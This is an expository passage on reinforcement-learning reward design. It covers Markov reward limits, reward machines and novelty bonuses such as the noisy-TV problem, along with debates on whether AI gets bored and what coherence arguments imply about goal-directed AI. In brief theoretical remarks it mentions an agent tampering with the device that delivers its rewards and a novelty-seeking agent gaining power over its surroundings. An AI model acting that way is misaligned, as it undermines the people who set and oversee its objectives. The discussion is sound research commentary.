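Designers of reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, face the same problem. They normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

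One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one of the states. Imagine a customer who visits two cafés in turn, North and South, and should order tea at one and coffee at the other. Either way round will do. Now try to set a fixed reward for each drink at each café:

- Tea at North and coffee at South must beat tea at both. The two policies differ only at South, so coffee must earn more than tea there.
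- Coffee at North and tea at South must beat coffee at both. These also differ only at South, so tea must earn more than coffee there.

No reward can satisfy both. The time-separable model of tea, coffee, tea failed because of the same contradiction, except that here places take the role of days. Including the previous drink in the record removes the contradiction here too.

The task "always move in the same direction" fails in a similar way for a robot on a grid whose state is only its position. Abel and colleagues also found such failures when they drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Their theorem does not cover rewards that depend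 on history, partly because the number of histories grows so quickly with length that learning from them may be impractical.

Later work replaced some of these counterexamples with exact conditions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those that are sensitive to risk. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* had already given a general condition, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates: a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies exactly when they satisfy the four axioms of coherence and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom requires that putting the same step before two different futures shrinks the gap in utility between them by exactly the discount factor γ. A lover of variety violates this, for example by liking coffee and tea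 equally at first but preferring coffee after a cup of tea.

### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) supply the missing memory with a machine that has a finite number of states. It changes state when certain events occur, and its current state determines which rewards the agent can earn. In their main example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

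*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) traces a similar task square by square. A robot beside the coffee machine steps left to get coffee, steps back, and goes down twice to the office, earning a reward of 1. If it had gone straight down, it would have finished on the same square with no reward. The reward therefore depends on the machine state as well as the robot's position. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that combining the two gives an ordinary problem with a Markov reward, so standard learning methods apply. Economists do the same when they add the habit stock to the state, except that a designer usually writes the machine, whereas Haskell derives the memory from the preferences.

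A reward machine can represent the first of the three diners with five states: one for the start and four for the combinations of last dish and run length. It can represent the second diner only if the number of days is limited. Without a limit, the frequency model needs an unbounded count of how many times something has happened, which a finite machine cannot keep, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out.

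Several newer designs add memory to get around this limit. Counting reward automata attach counters, which could record the numbers of porridges and curries. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that two counters can in principle express anything a computer can recognise, but that the learning problem grows with the highest number a counter can reach. It instead proposes a single stack, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. A policy that uses only the top few items is more compact than one that uses the whole stack. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) lets the memory hold numbers and text as well as yes-or-no facts.

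Other recent work deals with practical obstacles. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner's pay varies with the purity of the ore and the state of the market, so the machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards, whereas the original could output only fixed numbers. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds the machines from plain-language task descriptions, so designers may not have to write them by hand. An agent may also have to learn what to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) separates tasks by whether the reward helps the agent learn this. In the coffee task, the reward doesn't help at the crucial moment, because picking up the coffee earns nothing. Giving the agent the exact machine state removes the difficulty.

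More memory does not always improve a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises an earlier design in which both the rewards and the rules for changing state could depend on the entire history. Rewards that flexible make the machine itself unnecessary in theory.

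## A learner rewarded for novelty

A robot that earns a reward only when it delivers coffee may wander for a long time before it earns anything, and until then it has no way to tell good moves from bad ones. Designers often help such a learner by adding a novelty bonus. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total at each step as

reward = task reward + β × bonus

where β sets how much the bonus matters. As the bonus for one thing shrinks, the robot moves on to something else, much as a bored person would. What bores it depends on how the designer measures familiarity.

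### Counting visits

The simplest way to measure a state's novelty is to count the agent's visits to it. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives a common formula for the bonus, 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. If N includes the current visit, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. An agent that has entered one room 99 times and another three times therefore earns five times as much by entering the second room next as by entering the first.

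Unlike a diner's satiation, this loss of interest is permanent. The visit count never falls, so a room the agent has avoided for a year is no more rewarding than when the agent left. But the bonus never reaches zero. A hundred visits to the same room yield a total of about 18.6, and further visits raise the total without limit, though ever more slowly. A stricter version gives a reward of 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards.

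A robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice, so exact counts are of little use to it. One solution is a pseudo-count, which Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe as an effective count inferred from a predictor. If seeing an image again hardly changes the probability the predictor gives it, the predictor has probably seen many similar images.

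### Paying for surprise

A different approach is to pay the agent for observations that it fails to predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) define the bonus as −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it saw next. Suppose that a switch always turns on a lamp, and that the agent starts by giving this a probability of one half. With logarithms to base 2, the first press earns 1 bit. Once the agent is 99 per cent sure of the lamp, a press earns only 0.014 bits. (In their experiments, Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between a predicted summary of the next image and the actual summary.)

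"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" describes agents trained only on a bonus for failing to predict what they would see next. The study covered 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to judge the results. With one way of summarising the images, the agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, losing the last life brings back the original wall. The agent had seen that wall many times and could predict it well, so restarting earned little bonus and the agent learned to stay alive. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep up rallies so long that they broke the emulator.

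Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score often go together because game designers build in a curriculum that guides players through the game. In some games, though, the curious agent did worse than random play.

### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for surprise can keep earning reward from events it cannot learn to predict. A fair coin, for example, gives it 1 bit per toss, however many tosses it has watched. The usual illustration is a television that shows random images. Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2021) write in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewards of this kind, had identified the problem by 1991.

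Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their games, so they tested for it in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from a goal worth a reward of 1. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a TV to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

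The TV slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained long enough. These agents had a task reward as well as the bonus, so the experiment does not show what an agent with curiosity alone would do. Burda and colleagues also point out that this can happen even when the world is not truly random, because a weak model, or one that lacks some of the relevant information, can make a predictable event look just as surprising.

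### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction. In the version in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and looks for patterns that let it store the record in fewer bits. Its bonus is the number of bits it saves by finding a new pattern.

For example, suppose the agent has three recordings, each made of 1,000 frames that are either black or white. Storing one recording frame by frame takes 1,000 bits, while a short description such as "all black" or "alternating" might take 20.

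| Recording | Bits before study | Bits after study | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black, which the agent already knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating, which it has not yet noticed | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The black recording is boring because the agent has nothing left to learn from it, and the random one is boring because it contains no pattern to learn. The alternating one is rewarding once, while the agent learns its pattern, and then becomes boring too. Schmidhuber makes the same point about an agent that sits in the dark and one that watches white noise. In his terms, something can be simple and beautiful to an observer without being interesting, because interest depends on how fast the observer is still learning.

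The agent cannot know in advance what it will be able to learn. Schmidhuber expects it to lose interest in data it has so far failed to compress, and in patterns that would take too much effort to find. It might therefore abandon a difficult subject just before it began to understand it.

Measuring progress is also hard in practice. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several bonuses on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly the agent's model predicted the left half, averaging over five runs:

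| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Progress from a single update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

A model that predicted mid-grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07, so the agent rewarded for surprise had learned practically nothing about the left half. The agent rewarded for progress did much better, but still worse than moving at random, because the improvement from one update is a very noisy measure of how much there is to learn. Random movement was unusually effective here because the grid had no walls inside it. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in the last row, trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain at each place after learning, and rewards only error above that level.

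Hou and colleagues also use a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The agent is rewarded with the difference between that estimate and its present error. In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, this bonus faded to zero after about 150 steps for both a predictable and a random sequence. They then tested the bonus in Mountain Car, a standard driving simulation, with an added action that replaced the agent's readings with random numbers. Their agent visited 76.5 per cent of possible situations without the noise and 67.0 per cent with it, the smallest drop among seven methods.

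Without the noise, four of the other methods had covered more, so protection against noise can reduce exploration in a world that has none. One of the four trains several models and rewards the agent when they disagree. This reward fades once the models all make the same forecast for the noise, but with the noise the method's coverage still fell from 91.2 to 61.0 per cent. Another ignores features of the image that the agent's actions do not affect, which doesn't help if the agent holds the remote control. Its coverage fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent.

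### Novelty in language models

Developers now use novelty bonuses in training language models too, partly because reinforcement learning tends to make the models' answers more alike. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on correct answers narrows the range of answers a model produces, even on problems it has not solved. The method bases its bonus on the final answer alone, because there are far too many possible texts to count how often each one has appeared.

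*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead measures novelty from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a model less likely than the original model to solve a problem when both get many attempts. The novelty bonus removed this disadvantage.

Some of these bonuses reward variety more than novelty. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses hidden states to compare each response with others the model has just written to the same prompt. A response can earn the bonus even if the model wrote something similar earlier in training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* similarly distinguishes trying new things over the course of training from producing a varied batch of answers. Only the first requires a memory of earlier training. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL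 in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to the older methods, since it penalises an agent for observations that add nothing to what it has already seen.

Once training is over, a language model usually stops learning in this sense. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" and not curiously. Their text so far changes what they do next, but their weights stay the same. For a system to count as curious, Amayuelas and colleagues require it to do four things:

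- predict how its environment will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions from what it observes
- choose actions for the improvement it expects from them
- keep the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text it can currently draw on

An agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order without meeting these conditions. A curious agent would run the experiment it expected to learn the most from. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model could do some of this within its context, without changing its weights.

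### A changing reward and a fixed objective

Burda and colleagues remark that novelty bonuses must change over time "since what is new and novel becomes old and boring", but the rule for calculating the bonus can stay the same. Suppose an agent visits room A or room B on each of three days and earns 1/√N each time, where N is the number of visits it has made to that room, including the current one. Visiting A every day earns 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 = 2.28. Visiting A twice and then B earns 1 + 0.71 + 1 = 2.71. Both totals come from one utility function over histories, which the agent could have written down before the first day. After two visits to A, the agent prefers B, but its objective hasn't changed.

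The reward appears to change only if the agent doesn't keep track of its visits. An agent that observes only its current room can't see why the same room gives a reward of 1 today and 0.71 tomorrow. Creus Castanyer and colleagues solve this by adding the visit counts to the agent's observations, just as an economist adds the habit stock to the state. The reward is then a fixed function of the enlarged state, and they report that agents explore better as a result.

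The memory can be much larger for the other bonuses. If the bonus depends on prediction error, the relevant memory is the predictor, which may have millions of weights. Those weights depend on how the designer initialised the predictor as well as on what the agent has observed, so two agents with the same history could receive different bonuses for the same observation. In both cases the rule is still fixed. It would change if, say, a designer halved β midway through training.

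### Agents that want only to know

Some theorists begin with a utility function over histories and no task reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau developed an agent whose sole aim is to explore its world as well as possible. This idealised agent assigns a probability to each of many possible worlds and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares three utility functions for agents rewarded for novelty. The Shannon utility of a history is −log ξ, where ξ is the probability that the agent's mixture of possible worlds assigned to that history. The Square utility is −ξ. Both are higher for less probable histories. The third is information gain, the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, which was introduced in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking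 Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013).

Suppose an agent thinks a lever is equally likely to open a door or do nothing, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The first pull gives 1 bit of information gain, and later pulls give none. Tossing a coin that the agent knows is fair never gives any information gain, because each result has the same probability in every world the agent is considering. But each toss adds 1 bit to the Shannon utility. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, notes that the Shannon and information-gain agents have the same values when every possible world is deterministic. Their values differ when there is noise. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that the 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

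Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of these agents in a small maze. In one test, the agent knew the whole layout except the location of a dispenser, which paid out 75 per cent of the time. Once the agent found the dispenser, the payouts were the only thing it could not predict. The Shannon and Square agents stayed there to watch them, while the information-gain agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random.

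That agent could never have earned much reward. At each step it earns the drop in its uncertainty U, so its rewards are U₀ − U₁, U₁ − U₂ and so on, which add up to U₀ minus whatever uncertainty remains. With 100 equally likely locations, U₀ is about 6.6 bits, and without discounting this is the most the agent can earn. The count bonus has no such limit. When Aslanides and colleagues also made the layout of the maze uncertain, the information-gain agent had more to learn. It explored over 90 per cent of the maze within 440 steps and walked past the dispenser to do so.

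Orseau explains that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to a trap where nothing ever happens, even though it could predict everything there, because it would learn nothing. He also thinks that knowledge is unusually hard to fake. An agent could tamper with the device that delivers its rewards, but it would already know anything it planted in its environment for itself to discover.

Viteri and colleagues show how much the choice of utility can matter. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off the machine's display. Play leaves the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode, so inspection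 reveals everything that play would and more. Yet an agent always chooses play if it maximises discounted Shannon or Square rewards, or a count bonus over any fixed period of 64 steps or more.

These results concern agents that maximise their rewards perfectly, so better training would not help. Viteri and colleagues also find problems with some rewards for changes in belief. But total information gain without discounting always favours the more informative way of acting if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability.

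### Would a capable AI get bored?

The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou thinks that advanced AI would probably get bored, though he does not claim this is inevitable. In *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* (*Scientific American*, 2021), he describes boredom as a state whose function is to alert an agent to an unsatisfying situation and push it to do something else. He argues that autonomous learners need boredom because without it they might study the same fact over and over. He also worries that bored machines might behave badly, since bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank. He writes that a confined superintelligence "would also need to be entertained".

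Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI making as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would not, by default, experience boredom, though some people expect it to tire of the task eventually. Their reason is that a sense of fun comes from human biology and ancestry and is not part of every possible mind. An AI would have its own strange mixture of motives, they add, and if these included boredom, it would be bored by different things than humans are.

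Burda's maze gives Elpidorou some support, since agents without the curiosity bonus never reached the goal. But those agents did not develop boredom just because they needed it, and they kept failing until the researchers added a bonus. Other methods can also keep a learner from getting stuck, such as random moves, which beat three of the bonuses in Bhaskara and Wang's grid.

Planning can also lead an agent to explore. Aslanides and colleagues tested an agent rewarded only for the dispenser's payouts. It kept searching the maze because the dispenser was most likely to be somewhere it had not yet looked, and once it found the dispenser, it stayed there. Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal reward-maximiser would discover the uses of curiosity for itself, but he builds curiosity in to save computation, which real agents have in limited supply. A cube-maker could therefore investigate new alloys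 and factory designs intensively without ever losing its preference for cubes.

Whether a novelty bonus makes the agent tire of making cubes depends on the size of the bonus and on what else the agent can do. Suppose each cube is worth 1, the agent has made 100 of them, and it always chooses the option with the higher immediate reward. If β is 0.5, a completely new activity is worth at most 0.5, so the agent keeps making cubes. If β is 3, the next cube is worth about 1.3 including its bonus, and the new activity is worth 3, 2.1, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.3 on its first five turns. The agent takes those five turns and then goes back to cubes. An endless supply of new activities could keep it away from cubes permanently.

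The noisy TV supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI would find different things boring than people do. An agent that earns a bonus for surprise can keep watching static that would bore a person in a minute. The mechanisms also give little reason to expect bored machines to turn destructive, since the information-gain agent just wandered once it had nothing left to learn. An agent that still expected to find something new might be more of a concern if reaching it required power over its surroundings.

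"By default" is the weaker part of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply, because developers already train some language models with novelty bonuses. A model does not receive the bonus after training, but training might leave it with a lasting interest in new things. It might equally leave it with only a habit of varying its answers. Measuring how varied or accurate those answers are cannot show which has happened.

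## A traveller who pays to leave and pays to return: what coherence still rules out

An agent that tires of one thing and later goes back to it may have to pay for both changes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines someone who pays to get to Paris and then pays again to get home. The airline tells her, "Aha, I money pumped you!" She isn't worried, because she only wanted to be in Paris for a while.

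Suppose she starts with £1,000 and each flight costs £150. The airline describes her situation by city and money alone. At home, she gives up (home, £1,000) for (Paris, £850). In Paris, she gives up (Paris, £850) for (home, £700). If both choices reveal preferences, transitivity implies she would rather be at home with £700 than at home with £1,000, which is absurd for someone who likes money.

The absurdity disappears if the outcomes are histories. Suppose that a week in Paris is worth £400 to her, a second week in the same year only another £100, and moving there for good £50. Her values for four possible histories, in pounds, are then:

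| History | Money left | Value of Paris | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Moves to Paris for good | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Takes one trip | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Takes two trips | 400 | 500 | 900 |

One trip is the best of the four options. Once she is in Paris, she flies home, because that leads to 1,100 and staying leads to 900. Her ranking has no cycle, and she gets a holiday for her £300.

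### How a money pump works

The bank balance is the same under both explanations, so it cannot show which is right. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a clearer case of exploitation, set in 1955. A candidate is offered a full professorship at $5,000 but would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, for the pay. They would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts. After three exchanges, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats a version by Omohundro, in which someone with similar preferences about San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

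A candidate who knows that all three offers are coming can easily avoid being exploited. They foresee that if they accepted the associate contract, they would then pay to swap it for the full professorship and end up with their original job and $60 less. They prefer the assistant professorship to that, so they stop after one exchange. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version but constructs others that work against people who look ahead.

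Gustafsson counts a sure loss against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew in advance which choices they would face. If the airline doubled the fare after the traveller landed, we could infer nothing about her preferences from her loss.

The argument also depends on what counts as an outcome. Gustafsson uses "final outcome" for a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and points out that losing money is not irrational for someone who doesn't prefer having more of it. The argument therefore works only if "home with £700" leaves out nothing that matters to the traveller.

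### Offering the whole trip in advance

One way to check is to tell her the fares before she buys anything and let her choose between paying £300 for both flights and staying at home with the money. The traveller in the table chooses the flights, because 1,100 is more than 1,000.

The traveller differs from an agent that cares only about its money and which city it is in, but always finds the other city £200 better than its own. This agent refuses the package, which would leave it at home with £300 less. But if the airline sells the flights separately, the agent pays £150 for the first because being in Paris is worth £200 more to it, and once there it pays £150 to return for the same reason. It ends up at home with £300 less, the result it refused. If it had foreseen its return, it would have turned down the first flight too, so the test detects only agents that act on their current preferences.

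In a second round, the satiated traveller refuses another trip because it would lower her total from 1,100 to 900. The other agent keeps buying single flights until it can no longer afford a ticket, and its money falls from £1,000 to £700, £400 and finally £100.

A coherent traveller may accept a second round. Someone who loved Paris enough could buy the package three times without regret. The second round tests the explanation that one trip was enough for now, and changing the fare tests it more precisely. If another week is worth £100 to the traveller, they should go again at a return fare of £90 and refuse at £110.

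The package offer tests whether someone's choice of the whole conflicts with their choices of the parts. Redescribing the outcomes can remove even that conflict. Suppose a traveller refuses the package, then buys both flights separately for the same total, explaining that she likes to travel on impulse. We could value an impulsive trip at £400 and a planned one at £200. The planned trip then comes to £900, staying at home to £1,000 and the impulsive trip to £1,100, which fits all her choices.

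A persistent tester might propose that the airline ring the traveller with surprise offers next month. If she refuses, she can say that arranging a surprise spoils it. Each test becomes part of the history, so a utility function over histories can assign a value to having faced it. The explanations become harder to believe, but the coherence axioms do not rule them out.

### A utility function for twitching

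*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) showed with a short construction that this escape is always available. Shah, an AI safety researcher, was answering an argument about superintelligent AI. According to the argument, if an agent violates coherence, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's own and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A superintelligent agent would not make such mistakes where humans could notice them, so we should model it as maximising expected utility, and many people think expected-utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that the dangers come from agents that pursue goals, and that coherence does not imply having goals in the ordinary sense.

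Take any policy π that gives one action for every history. For each history h and action a, let U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action that π takes after h, and 0 otherwise. The utility of a whole run is the sum over its steps. The proof that π maximises this utility takes three lines for a run of T steps:

- No step yields more than 1, so no policy can get more than T.
- π takes its own action after every history it meets, so it gets 1 at every step and T in total, whatever the environment does.
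- The expected utility of π is therefore T, and no policy can have more.

The proof assumes that every run has the same length. If an action could prolong the run, an agent might give up one point now to collect several later. We can prevent this by setting the utility to 0 for the step at which the agent first departs from π and for every later step. An agent that departs at step k then gets k − 1, while following π would have given it at least k. If π is stochastic, U can give 1 to every action π might take.

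A robot could lie on the floor and twitch left, right, right, left, whatever happens around it. If each twitch that matches this pattern earns one point, the robot scores 4 out of 4, and twitching left four times would score only 2. The robot is a perfect maximiser and satisfies all four axioms. But it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. If it were, it would have a reason to protect its battery.

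This utility function is useless for prediction, because we can't calculate U for a new situation without already knowing what the robot would do there. We can't detect the trick from the size of the robot's preference memory either, since the robot only has to remember its place in the pattern.

Shah adds that the axioms require very little when there is no uncertainty. Most of them concern lotteries, so without lotteries mainly transitivity remains. An observer who sees an agent bring about one history can always rank that history first. But Shah's conclusion covers only what intelligence alone implies. People might still build goal-directed agents for reasons unrelated to the axioms.

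### Which differences may count

Shah's construction lets an agent care about any difference between two histories. The philosopher John Broome had already proposed limits on this freedom in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

Redescribing outcomes is often reasonable. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple. When offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one and leaves the big one for the host. These choices look like a cycle if outcomes are described only by the fruit the guest takes, but not if the description also includes whether taking it was polite.

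Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than climb mountains, and rather climb mountains than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. He therefore counts "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" as different outcomes. His ranking then no longer contains a cycle. From best to worst, it is home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home instead of the mountains.

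Broome points out that if people may split outcomes however they like, they can explain away any cycle of preferences, and transitivity rules out nothing. He suggests two alternative remedies. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any split but require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way.

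Both remedies allow the traveller's holiday, since a week in Paris is an obvious reason to prefer one history to another. They exclude the robot's utility function, because nothing makes a left twitch at noon better than a right one. The impulsive traveller is a harder case because someone has to judge whether planning a trip really makes it worse, and the axioms are no help with that.

Broome uses this need for judgement to argue against moderate Humeanism, a view descended from David Hume's. On this view, preferences can be irrational only in combination, when they are inconsistent with each other. Moderate Humeans cannot accept either remedy, because both declare some individual preferences irrational. Broome concludes that they must allow any pattern of choices or give up their view.

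The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue them by asking Maurice to choose between "home instead of Rome" and the mountains, a choice he could never actually face. If Maurice prefers the former, he really does care about what he turned down. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices, but because going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She may well prefer skiing in the mountains to staying at home in any circumstances, so she fails Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that a description captures what matters to the agent, and that a separate theory would have to explain which descriptions do.

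Broome's limits concern which preferences are rational, so they are more useful for judging the traveller than for predicting what a machine will do. A machine with an irrational preference will still act on it.

### Risks that did not come true

An agent may care about things that could have happened but didn't. Suppose a parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the treat but prefers tossing a coin to handing it to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it", this preference violates independence, because a lottery between two equally good outcomes should be exactly as good as either.

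Suppose Ann wins the toss. A parent who considers only what can still happen faces the original choice again, and still prefers a toss to giving Ann the treat. If each new toss costs a penny, the parent keeps paying and never hands over the treat.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejected the assumption that leads to this result. He argued that an agent with such preferences has already borne the risk that did not come true, and in that sense has consumed it. This past risk can still matter to what the agent should do now. The parent can therefore give the treat to Ann, because Ben has already had his chance.

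Two principles conflict here. Dynamic consistency, which Haskell's method also requires, means that an agent's plans agree with her later preferences. Consequentialism, as the term is used in this debate, requires agents to ignore the part of the decision tree that is behind them. Under standard assumptions, anyone who satisfies both must maximise expected utility. Machina keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. The traveller also violates consequentialism if we describe her outcomes by city and money, because she turns down the second trip on account of the first.

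Describing the outcomes in more detail can restore expected utility. Suppose the treat is worth 10 if a child gets it after a fair toss and 8 if the parent simply picks a child. The parent then prefers tossing to picking. After the toss, giving Ann the treat is worth 10 and tossing again is worth 10 minus a penny, so the parent doesn't toss again. This behaviour violated independence when the two outcomes differed only in which child got the treat, but it satisfies independence over the four outcomes that also specify how the child was chosen.

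Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that most arguments about dynamic inconsistency have concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, and extend the debate to preferences for fairness. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends agents like the parent more generally. If an agent values a lottery for its own sake, not just for its prizes, bad results in a series of choices cannot establish that the agent is irrational. The parent has paid for a fair procedure. But a parent who kept paying for more tosses would be hard to defend on grounds of fairness, since Ben had an equal chance the first time.

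### Limiting what the utility can depend on

Coherence rules out a great deal once we specify what the agent's utility may depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the world is deterministic and the agent's utility depends only on the state of the world at some final time.

Suppose an agent can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is. If it stays in state A when it could have moved to B, A must be at least as good as B. It also stays in B when it could have moved to A, so B must be at least as good as A. The same holds for every pair, so the agent's policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case any policy would be optimal. More generally, by the theorem, the policies that only complete indifference can justify are those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

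The airline's argument works under a restriction of this kind. Suppose the traveller cares only about her final city and her remaining money, and write H and P for the values in pounds of ending up at home and in Paris. Suppose also that on the last day she would buy a £150 ticket out of whichever city she was in. Buying the ticket makes sense at home only if P − 150 is at least H, and in Paris only if H − 150 is at least P. Adding the two conditions gives −300 ≥ 0, so no values of H and P can justify her policy. Because moving costs money, staying put is optimal in both cities as long as H and P differ by no more than £150.

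This restriction also rules out the traveller's sensible holiday, because it ignores where she has been. Adding the number of trips she has taken this year to the final state fixes this. The totals in the first table then apply again, so one trip is optimal and a second at the same fare is a mistake. This small amount of memory in her preferences is enough to allow for satiation, and it is still incoherent for her to buy flights until her money runs out.

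In the theorem, the agent loses by its own standards when it faces a series of choices, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* presents this as an answer to people who say that nobody will ever try to money-pump them. But the result depends on the agent getting rewards only at the final step. If we can also choose rewards for earlier steps, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever the agent does.

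The reply to Shah is that coherence was always about utility over some specific set of things, such as distant outcomes. This fairly describes what the arguments can establish. But the theorem assumes that the agent cares about distant outcomes, and someone still has to find out whether a given agent does.

### Simpler descriptions and repeated trials

Some of Shah's critics appeal to simplicity. They consider an agent goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser gives a shorter or easier way to predict it than describing its mechanism. A chess program qualifies because looking for strong moves is an easier way to predict its play than working through its code by hand. The twitching robot does not qualify, because a program that prints "left, right, right, left" predicts it perfectly. A program that models the world and then maximises U needs the same pattern inside U, plus the machinery for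 modelling and maximising.

The traveller also passes this test. Suppose the airline makes her an offer every month for two years, at varying fares. We could list her 24 answers, or we could say that she buys when the return fare is under £400 and she has not travelled in the past year. If this rule fits her answers, it describes them more briefly than the list does and also predicts her answer to the next offer.

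Simplicity also excludes most of the policies covered by Shah's proof. Consider a machine that receives one of two signals each second and stores an unrelated response to every possible sequence of signals. After five minutes it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build it. But this argument doesn't exclude the twitching robot, whose mechanism is very simple. It shows that real agents follow compact rules, and a compact rule need not involve a goal.

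The test also depends on who makes the predictions. Someone who knows little about computers may predict a laptop best by treating it as stubborn, but that doesn't mean the laptop has ambitions we should worry about. Measuring simplicity by program length instead of human convenience removes part of this problem, though the length still depends on the programming language. Simplicity is also an extra assumption, since the four axioms allow a utility function of any complexity.

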